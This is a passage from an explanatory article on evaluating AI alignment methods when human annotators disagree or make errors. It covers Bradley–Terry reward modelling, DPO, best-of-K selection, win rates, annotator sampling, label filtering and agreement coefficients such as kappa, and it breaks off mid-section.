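# Evaluating AI alignment methods when human feedback is noisy and people disagree

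## From individual judgments to a benchmark score

A large language model first learns to estimate which word comes next in a text, and repeating that step produces fluent prose. The model may still ignore an instruction, invent a fact or write something abusive. After this training, developers therefore apply an *alignment method*, a procedure that changes the model's answers, or the choice among them, to bring them closer to what people want. Most alignment methods draw on human judgments because people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can define it in advance (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). An *annotator*, a person who judges model answers, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

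Researchers also use judgments of this kind to test whether the method worked. They show annotators answers from two systems and publish the percentage of choices that favored each one. In both uses, an average of the judgments does not show whether it was shaped by annotators' mistakes or by real differences in what they want. The average can also hide a group of people whom the winning system serves badly.

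### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers and one or more judgments of which answer is better. Projects collect these judgments in different forms. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Other projects ask for scores. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies HelpSteer2 and one other dataset, infers preferences from the difference between two answers' scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

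To learn from such pairs, or to rank systems with them, researchers need a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. With s(a) and s(b) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

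P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of these chances, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts have no common zero unless somebody sets one.

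The formula makes the strong assumption that each answer has one score, the same for everybody, and that people depart from the order of the scores only by chance. If answer a scores 2 points above answer b and an annotator picks b, the model treats that choice as one of the 12 in 100 that random variation produces, whatever the annotator's reasons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this the preference homogeneity assumption. They prove that a mixture of people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model does not in general follow one.

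Suppose that half of the annotators score answer a 2 points above b and score b and c equally, while the other half score a and b equally and score b 2 points above c. Across all annotators, a beats b 69% of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single set of scores fitted to those two figures implies that a beats c 83% of the time, but the true figure is 88%, because every annotator scores a 2 points above c. No single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, however many judgments the researchers collect.

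Preferences can violate the model's assumptions more visibly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a because they judge each pair on a different quality. It also cites a proof that pairwise choices alone do not identify the hidden mix of preferences in a population; researchers need rankings of three or more answers for that.

Still, methods that rest on the formula have worked well where annotators largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which seems right. The approximation is good for comparing a correct sum with an incorrect one, but much worse for questions on which people have settled and opposite tastes.

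### Three ways to use the judgments

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on preference pairs. For each pair, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of the annotator's choice from the model's current scores. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.11 for a choice with a probability of 90% and 2.30 for one with a probability of 10%. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty, so preferred answers gradually score higher and rejected ones lower.

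In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no new human judgments. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score as the language model moves away from its starting version, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on answers very different from those it learned from.

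*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective just described, score minus a penalty for drift, and use a known fact about it. Call the weight of the drift penalty c. The best possible language model under that objective gives an answer y a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/c), where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for the answer and r(y) is its score. Solving for the score gives:

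r(y) = c · log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can compute the rest from probabilities that the two language models already supply. They can therefore put c · log(p/p₀) in place of the score and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Suppose c is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer a and halved that of answer b. The implied score gap is log 4, about 1.39, and the implied chance that an annotator prefers a is 80%.

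Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is simpler to run but rests on the same assumption about people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one, "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

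*Best-of-K selection* generates K answers to a prompt, estimates a score for each and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. (Most papers write N instead of K.) The scores may come from a reward model or from an *automated judge*, a language model that researchers prompt to compare or score answers in place of people. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the method needs no extra training and works on top of either RLHF or DPO.

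A larger K gives the system more chances to find a good answer, but also more chances to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that, for three language models solving grade-school mathematics problems, the reward model's score kept rising with K while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Anyone can detect this overrating in mathematics by checking the answers, but for a request such as "help me write to my landlord", only more human judgments can reveal it.

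### From labels to a headline figure

Zhang and colleagues describe majority vote as the standard way to combine several annotators' judgments of the same pair. A three-to-two split then gets the same label as a unanimous vote by all five annotators. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, add that major public preference datasets carry either a single annotator's judgment or a single consensus label for each pair.

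The answer that ranks first can depend on whether a benchmark counts majority wins or averages vote shares. For example, suppose three annotators rank three answers a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. By majority, a beats both b and c, so it comes first. By average vote share, b comes first, because it takes 40% of the votes against a and 100% against c, an average of 70%, while a takes 60% against each rival.

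Halpern and colleagues show that these two approaches amount to old voting rules. With unlimited data and no limits on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the vote shares ranks answers by the Borda rule, which uses their average share of votes against a randomly drawn alternative. Fitting the model to majority labels instead ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts the contests each answer wins. The Borda rule favors answers that most people can accept, and critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. Both rules favor some kinds of answers over others, though developers often treat the majority vote as a neutral way to clean data.

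A *benchmark* adds a fixed set of prompts, the systems under comparison, the annotators or automated judge, and a rule for turning the labels into a score. The most common score is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judges prefer a system's answer to an opponent's, with a stated rule for ties. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose prompts they had excluded from training. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85 ± 3% of the time. A win rate depends on the opponent, and this one fell to 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 also received a few worked examples in its prompt.

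Researchers also commonly report the average score, and choosing between it and the win rate can change the conclusion about a method. Best-of-K was statistically inferior in earlier theoretical work that measured the expected true reward of its answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analysed the win rate instead and proved that best-of-K is optimal if K is properly tuned and the models meet mild conditions. They also proved that earlier alternatives to best-of-K are suboptimal by win rate.

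### Why two annotators differ

In the InstructGPT project, two annotators who judged the same pair of responses agreed about 73% of the time. The disagreements could have come from three different sources.

One source is error, as when an annotator misreads the instructions, clicks the wrong button, gets tired or misses a false statement in a confident paragraph. *Annotator noise* here covers judgments that the same person would not stand by on careful reconsideration. It also covers answers from people who have no view, a case that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes from survey research. Such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and may answer differently a few months later. An annotator choosing between two equally routine greetings is in much the same position.

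Ambiguity is another source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to the PostgreSQL database program. One response was an in-character introduction as a robust and scalable server. The other showed the program's command prompt, ready for input. Both are sensible readings of the request, so two annotators with identical tastes could still disagree about which response is better. Annotators are especially likely to face this problem because they seldom wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to infer what the user meant, and acknowledged that the inference might be wrong.

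The instructions to annotators can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Even careful projects can change the criterion between stages. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training judgments, but in the final evaluation they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator could follow the instructions correctly at both stages and still label the same pair of responses in opposite ways.

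Finally, people may understand the prompt and the criterion in the same way but want different answers. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one model wrote 356 words when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Some annotators prefer the long answer and others the short one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people may welcome a cautious answer when safety is at stake but dislike one in casual conversation. Such stable differences are called *heterogeneous preferences*.

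An evaluator needs to know why annotators disagree because the remedies differ. More judgments help when the cause is error. If each annotator independently picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, and a larger panel does better. But if the same fluent falsehood fools most annotators, a larger panel will usually pick it too. More judgments also don't help the minority when people's preferences really differ. If 60% of people prefer answer a and 40% prefer b, a panel of a thousand will almost certainly show that a wins, and the 40% will still get the answer they like less. If the prompt is ambiguous, a larger panel measures how common each reading is, which is seldom what the evaluator wants to know.

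Researchers disagree about how to handle ambiguity. Xu and colleagues treat ambiguity and subjectivity as legitimate sources of variation that dataset builders should preserve, and they recommend better training and clearer guidelines only for errors. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a criterion that annotators interpret differently to be a flaw in the measuring instrument, which builders should fix. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish ambiguity in users' prompts from ambiguity in annotators' instructions. A benchmark should include some vague prompts because users write them, but evaluators should fix vague wording in their own instructions.

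A 60–40 split gives the same Bradley–Terry score gap, 0.41, whether the minority made mistakes, read the prompt differently or had different tastes. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that different tastes and ambiguous prompts account for more of the disagreement than mistakes do.

### A running example

In this invented example, developers apply two alignment methods, X and Y, to the same language model, and each resulting system answers four prompts. Five annotators score every answer from 0 to 10. Annotators 1 to 3 form group A, and annotators 4 and 5 form group B.

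| Prompt | Method | Annotator 1 (A) | Annotator 2 (A) | Annotator 3 (A) | Annotator 4 (B) | Annotator 5 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | X | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | X | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | X | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Each annotator's two scores for a prompt give one comparison, for a total of 20, with no ties. X wins all five comparisons on each of prompts 1 and 2 and three of five on each of prompts 3 and 4, so its win rate is 16 of 20, or 80%. X also wins the majority vote on all four prompts. Its mean score is higher too, at 7.2 (144/20) against Y's 6.8 (136/20).

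A benchmark using any of these figures would rank X first, but X may not be the better method. Annotators 4 and 5 gave X's answers to the last two prompts a 3 and a 2, while both gave Y's answers a 6.

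## Choosing the prompts, answers and annotators

In the invented example, X's poor scores with annotators 4 and 5 are visible only because the benchmark included prompts 3 and 4 and annotators from group B. A *contested item* is a prompt or preference pair on which annotators substantially disagree. Benchmark designers determine, often unintentionally, how many contested items a benchmark contains and whether anyone can identify them later.

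### Prompts

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real requests to chatbots. A win rate on such prompts reflects ordinary use, but a topic people rarely ask about may account for only a few prompts, however strongly they disagree about it.

Annotators can also write the prompts themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people and steered them toward controversial and value-laden subjects. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four models, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data. Annotators who write their own prompts don't have to guess what a stranger meant. But only one person rates the answers to each prompt. If one participant likes a cautious answer about abortion and another dislikes a cautious answer about immigration,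 nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the people or the prompts.

Measuring disagreement directly requires several people to judge the same prompt and answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that combines shared prompts with prompts from the annotators. Its developers had a language model draft the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, among other topics. Disagreement on the shared prompts is therefore mostly about things like travel plans and professional emails, and probably understates how far the same people would differ over politics.

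### Candidate answers

Annotators can express a preference only if one of the answers on offer satisfies it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates writes only secular replies, the dataset will not include the first group's preference, however many religious annotators the project recruits.

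To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four short answers. The language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four, one of which was its default answer. The researchers hand-picked the other three from answers the model had written to reflect different values. They labeled two as opposite poles of a value dimension and the third as balanced between them.

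For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. In all five countries, scores centered on "balanced" but varied widely among participants. Differences between countries were small.

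The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, 20 times each. An automated judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it on the same scale of 1, 0.5 or 0. In English, nearly every model scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, while in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

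The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which American participants picked 61% of the time and Indian participants 35%, so the 41% does not mean that the other 59% of people dislike what current models write. The exclusion is reasonable because the default usually expressed self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. But it leaves few choices per person. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, and about five or six choices remained after the exclusion, fewer than three per dimension. Averages of so few choices vary widely even among people with identical values, so some of the apparent variety is probably annotator noise. When the researchers put the default choices back, the scores shifted toward self-expression, but a significant minority still favored survival values.

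The finding about the models doesn't depend on those averages. Most preference datasets use *temperature sampling*, in which the model generates each candidate answer independently, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across the models, 15% of sets of four such answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. More randomness did not reliably raise these percentages, because it varies the wording more than the values.

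*Negatively correlated sampling* makes an answer less likely to appear once the set contains a similar one. The researchers did this by prompting one model to write four responses at once, representing "diverse values", without naming the values they were measuring. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers. As a rough comparison, if each independent answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, four answers would include a traditional one 15% of the time, and it would take 23 answers to reach 60%.

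Better coverage also changed what alignment methods could learn. The researchers used three sets of candidate answers to the PRISM prompts, had a GPT-4o judge pick the answer closest to a target value, and trained two Llama models on the choices. When they used DPO to steer the smaller model toward traditional values, it beat its original version 49% of the time after training on independent answers from one model, 56% with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and 81% with negatively correlated answers from one model. Negatively correlated answers did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The same judge picked the training answers and graded the results, which would be a serious flaw in a test of whether people liked the trained models. It matters less here because the experiment tests only whether the candidates vary enough for a method to learn the judge's preferences.

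Community Alignment applies this sampling on a large scale. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer.

The evidence for the method covers two value dimensions, each of which combines several attitudes. The judge's definition of self-expression, for example, includes environmental protection, gender equality and a wish for more say in politics. The judge's labels matched hand labels on 80 to 91% of the survey answers and 78 to 86% of the PRISM pairs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues consider their negative result, that ordinary sampling misses these values, stronger than their positive one. Such data is also limited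 as a benchmark, because answers written to differ in values will divide people more often than two ordinary answers would. The resulting rate of disagreement shows what people can disagree about. To estimate how often users of a given system would disagree, an evaluator needs that system's ordinary answers.

### Annotators

A small panel can miss a group altogether. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that 28 of the 115 annotators supplied most of Anthropic's HH dataset, an early and widely used collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. If 5% of a population shares some outlook, a random panel of 28 has a 24% chance of including nobody who holds it.

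Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from survey research, which means defining the target population, setting quotas for its subgroups, recruiting through several channels, and weighting the results afterwards if some groups are still underrepresented. They also cite an analysis that found developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whose preferences a developer's win rates reflect.

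Quotas are hard to fill even for a well-funded project. PRISM drew participants from 75 countries, but all of them were English-speaking crowdworkers, and only its British and American samples matched the census. Community Alignment set targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education and missed several of them. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the annotators in India were men. After a second wave of recruitment, the team extracted a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education. All annotators needed some English, even those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese. The dataset can show that people within a country disagree, but it is a poor basis for estimating what share of Indians or Brazilians would take each side.

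### How many judgments per item

Suppose a project can afford 2,000 judgments. It can have 2,000 items judged once or 200 items judged ten times. If n is the number of items and k the number of judgments for each, and a different randomly chosen person makes each judgment, the uncertainty in the win rate is:

variance of the win rate = B/n + W/(n·k)

B is the variance between items in the true share of people who prefer the system. W is the average variance of a single judgment within an item. The budget fixes n·k at 2,000, so the second term is the same for every plan. The first term shrinks as the number of items grows, so more items are always better for estimating a win rate.

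For example, if 90% of people prefer the system's answers on half of the prompts and 30% prefer them on the other half, its true win rate is 60%, B is 0.09 and W is 0.15.

| Plan | Standard error of the win rate | What the plan shows about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 items, judged once | 1.1 points | Nothing |
| 1,000 items, judged twice | 1.3 points | How common it is on average |
| 200 items, judged ten times | 2.3 points | Roughly which items are contested |

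With one judgment per item, this system can't be distinguished from one that 60% of people prefer on every prompt. Two judgments per item are enough to tell them apart, because two annotators would disagree on 30% of the items for this system and 48% for the other. But two judgments provide little information about any particular item, and even ten leave some uncertainty. If 90% of people agree on an item, at least eight of ten annotators will choose the popular answer 93% of the time, but at least eight will also agree with each other 11% of the time on an item that splits people evenly.

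Experimental results mostly match the formula. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, in machine translation, rating each document once gave more consistent system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. Adding items helped most when the metric counted wins, while adding ratings per item helped most when the metric was mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's scores and the human ones) or compared whole distributions of ratings. With mean absolute error, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each to show a significant difference, far more than most test sets have.

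The formula also assumes that no annotator judges more than one item. In practice each judges many, and one harsh or careless annotator can shift the results on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this in simulations based on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. With mean absolute error as the metric, this raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100.

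A team that wants both a precise win rate and an estimate of disagreement can split its budget. It could have 1,000 items judged once and another 100, chosen at random, judged ten times. If it chooses the 100 because they look controversial, it will overstate how much people disagree.

### Response formats

When annotators must choose one of two answers, the data can't show whether an even split comes from indifference or disagreement. A panel will split about evenly between two equally routine greetings because nobody cares which one wins. It may also split evenly between a blunt and a gentle reply to a grieving user, because half of the annotators strongly prefer each. *SoliReward* (2025), which deals with models that generate video, notes that forced choices between similar candidates add considerable noise. A "tie" option helps, but annotators need a common threshold for using it, which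 *SoliReward* considers difficult to define.

Asking how strong a preference is separates the two situations better. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair, could call a tie, and marked a preference as slight or significant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could therefore set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, and study those on which annotators really disagreed. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer separately, so the data also show when both answers are bad. A pairwise choice would not show that, or that annotator 5 gave X a 2 rather than a 5 in the running example. Xu and colleagues add that pairwise comparisons tend to favor assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and suggest collecting feedback in several formats together.

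Finer scales also count smaller differences as disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales, with about three people per answer. Ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, but that figure includes cases where people chose 4 and 5, which a two-point scale would record as agreement. Rates of disagreement from studies with different formats are therefore not comparable.

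The rating format can also affect the trained model. Ali and colleagues collapsed their five-point ratings to a two-point scale, trained models on both versions, and found that the five-point version reduced toxicity by about 22% more. However, the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also provided less data.

### Individual judgments and identities

HelpSteer2's developers first published only the mean score for each answer and later released the individual judgments, as Xu and colleagues report. The individual judgments are needed to tell whether annotators agreed, because a mean of 3 can come from five 3s or from a mixture of 1s and 5s.

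Individual judgments are more informative when they are linked to the annotators who made them. Suppose the running example's designers had published only that X won 3–2 on both prompt 3 and prompt 4. The two dissenters might have been different people each time, which would suggest annotator noise or differences specific to a prompt. But annotators 4 and 5 dissented both times, which suggests a group that X serves badly. Pseudonymous identifiers are enough to reveal this pattern, and a profile of each annotator may help to explain it. PRISM supplies both, but its median annotator made only 19 comparisons, compared with 67 in Community Alignment. More comparisons per person give researchers a better chance of separating stable tastes from a few odd choices.

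Ali and colleagues also compared training on every individual rating with training on majority votes. Models trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more. Part of this gain may come from having more data, because a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers, while the full data contain 5,475 ratings for the same quality. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

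### Filtering and checking labels

Filtering annotators with tests that have an obvious answer can remove errors without removing differences in taste. The Community Alignment team inserted attention tests, such as a prompt requesting a school essay where only one of the four answers was an essay and the others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. They removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests during training. Together with other quality checks, this excluded more than 350 people.

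Filtering by disagreement is much riskier, because disagreement alone doesn't distinguish errors from minority views. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement. The release had about 10,000 pairs, and the full set they analyzed had about 12,000. If disagreement explains the whole difference, the filter removed about one pair in six. A researcher who used the original release to study how people differ would have been missing the clearest cases.

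In the running example, if the designers keep only prompts on which all five annotators prefer the same answer, they drop prompts 3 and 4. X's win rate then rises from 80% to 100% and group B's low scores disappear, although neither system has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that excluding inconsistent annotators or items may discard valid signal along with noise, and they describe a milder alternative that gives doubtful judgments less weight. This alternative still reduces a minority's influence if the weights depend on how often people disagree with one another.

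Filtering is particularly important for reward model benchmarks because most of them count how often a model picks the "correct" answer. The first RewardBench took many of its pairs from existing benchmarks, and its developers verified the labels by hand, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new prompts written by people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that it contains 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except in the ties category, each case has one chosen and three rejected answers.

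Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of the drop may come from the format, because a random guess is right 25% of the time with four answers and 50% with two. The format also cannot represent an item on which 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another. Benchmark builders must either leave such an item out or treat the majority's choice as correct. The ties subset is an exception, but users can drop it, as *Beyond Rubrics* did because the subset did not fit its setup.

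Other benchmarks deal with disagreement in different ways when they check their labels:

- In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctoral-level training rank long research reports. When their rankings differ, they discuss the case until they agree. The item survives, but the published label no longer shows that experts differed.
- The developers of *UniSRM* (2026), a reward model for speech, asked three people to judge each test pair and kept it only if the majority matched a label from Google's Gemini model. They did so to avoid ambiguous cases. A 2–1 split survives if Gemini sides with the two, so the filter favors human opinions that Gemini shares.
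- *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs, with agreement of around 80%. The check covers about 67 pairs, so the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. Contested items evidently remain in the benchmark, but without a mark to identify them.
- *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, relies on two language models to review its items and a third to settle their disagreements. Its developers inspected 20% of the items by hand. They also removed standard refusals from the safety items, although annotators often disagree about refusals.

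Consensus labels are reasonable for mathematics or working code. A score on a benchmark that uses them measures whether a reward model recognizes an answer that is better for practically everyone. Even a high score is no evidence of what the model does when the better answer depends on who is asking.

### When the correct answer depends on the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still has a correct answer to each question, but that answer depends on the user. Its questions come from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA, which links each question to the user's earlier questions and to a rubric, a list of points that this user wants the answer to address. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, a chosen answer written to follow the rubric and a rejected answer written to avoid the rubric's points. The benchmark has 2,830 such pairs, covering arts, lifestyle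 and society, with one question per user.

Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 and rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The researchers conclude that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but on questions about society, the chosen answers also averaged higher for helpfulness, at 4.97 compared with 4.30. A reward model could therefore sometimes pick correctly just by recognizing the generally better answer.

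The best result in any domain was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash achieved on the lifestyle questions. Much higher scores are possible, since the same model scored between 97.78% and 99.09% when the researchers gave it the user's rubric. In the main test, the reward models saw neither the rubric nor the user's history, so their scores mainly measure how often the user's wishes coincide with general taste. Style also contributes something, since simple classifiers that saw only features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of" reached 61 to 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the user's raw history lowered the reward models' accuracy on average, but training a separate model to turn that history into a likely rubric recovered the loss and often produced a gain.

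Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models that score better on the benchmark lead to better answers. They used six reward models to guide a small language model, once through best-of-K selection with K = 16 and once through reinforcement learning. An automated judge with access to the rubrics scored the answers. The rank correlation between the benchmark scores and the judge's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.26 for best-of-K and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two earlier personalized benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

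Six reward models are too few to support the researchers' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts performance. With only six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The top reward model on the benchmark also came first in practice, but the bottom one came second in practice with both methods. The reinforcement learning was also unstable. The researchers ran it without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and several of the trained models did worse than the untrained one in at least one domain. The benchmark can show whether a reward model picks the answer that fits a user's criteria, but it is still unclear whether choosing a reward model by this score would give that user better answers.

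## Measuring disagreement and separating it from error

The simplest measure of disagreement is *raw agreement*, the chance that two randomly picked annotators make the same choice on an item. The five annotators in the running example form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on prompts 1 and 2, so raw agreement is 100%. On prompts 3 and 4, where X wins 3–2, the three pairs within the majority agree, as does the one pair within the minority, so raw agreement is 40%. The average over the four prompts is 70%.

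That figure is hard to judge alone, because two people tossing coins would agree half of the time. Researchers therefore usually publish a coefficient that corrects for luck:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Cohen's kappa* compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each uses each label. *Fleiss' kappa* handles larger panels and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. If 80% of all votes carry one label and 20% the other, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

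### What counts as chance

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if one label dominates. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the formula also puts chance agreement at 99.5%, so kappa is 0. On another question in the same check, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, because chance agreement was only about 50%. The zero is partly reasonable, because one rejection in 200 is too few to tell whether the annotators would reject the same bad pairs. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether automated judges favor their own answers, reports how often all three of its annotators agreed (81%) because its labels were also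 very uneven.

In a comparison of two systems, the label frequencies also depend on how the researchers code the votes. They can record which system each annotator chose, or whether the chosen answer was on the left or the right of the screen. The running example gives very different results:

| Coding of the same 20 votes | Split between the two labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
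|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 16–4 | 70% | 68% | 0.06 |
| Left or right, X on the left for prompts 1 and 3 | 10–10 | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Left or right, X on the left for prompts 1 and 2 | 14–6 | 70% | 58% | 0.29 |

The annotators' choices are the same in every row, so raw agreement stays at 70%. When the votes are coded as X or Y, kappa treats the annotators' shared preference for X as chance agreement. It then measures only whether they agree on which prompts X does worse, and they barely do. When the votes are coded by position, the same preference counts as agreement beyond chance, because X is on the left for some prompts and on the right for others.

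Both codings are legitimate. Researchers can code votes by position to measure whether annotators recognize the same answer as better, or by system to measure whether they agree about where the stronger system fails. When votes are coded by position and the benchmark has many prompts with randomly placed answers, about half of the votes fall on each side and kappa settles near 0.40. A paper that reports kappa should also state the raw agreement, the coding, the frequency of each label, the treatment of ties and the number of annotators per item, because readers need these to interpret it.

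*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and can be computed when some judgments are missing. For unordered labels, it is close to Fleiss' kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. It is 0.11 for the first row of the table and 0.43 for the second. Its main advantage is that researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For ratings from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 can count much less than one between 1 and 5. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also allow this. With quadratic weights on a five-level scale, a gap of four levels counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

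### Disagreement on a single item

A coefficient describes a whole dataset. To find the contested items in it, researchers can compute the *vote entropy* of each item. If p is the share of votes for an option, then:

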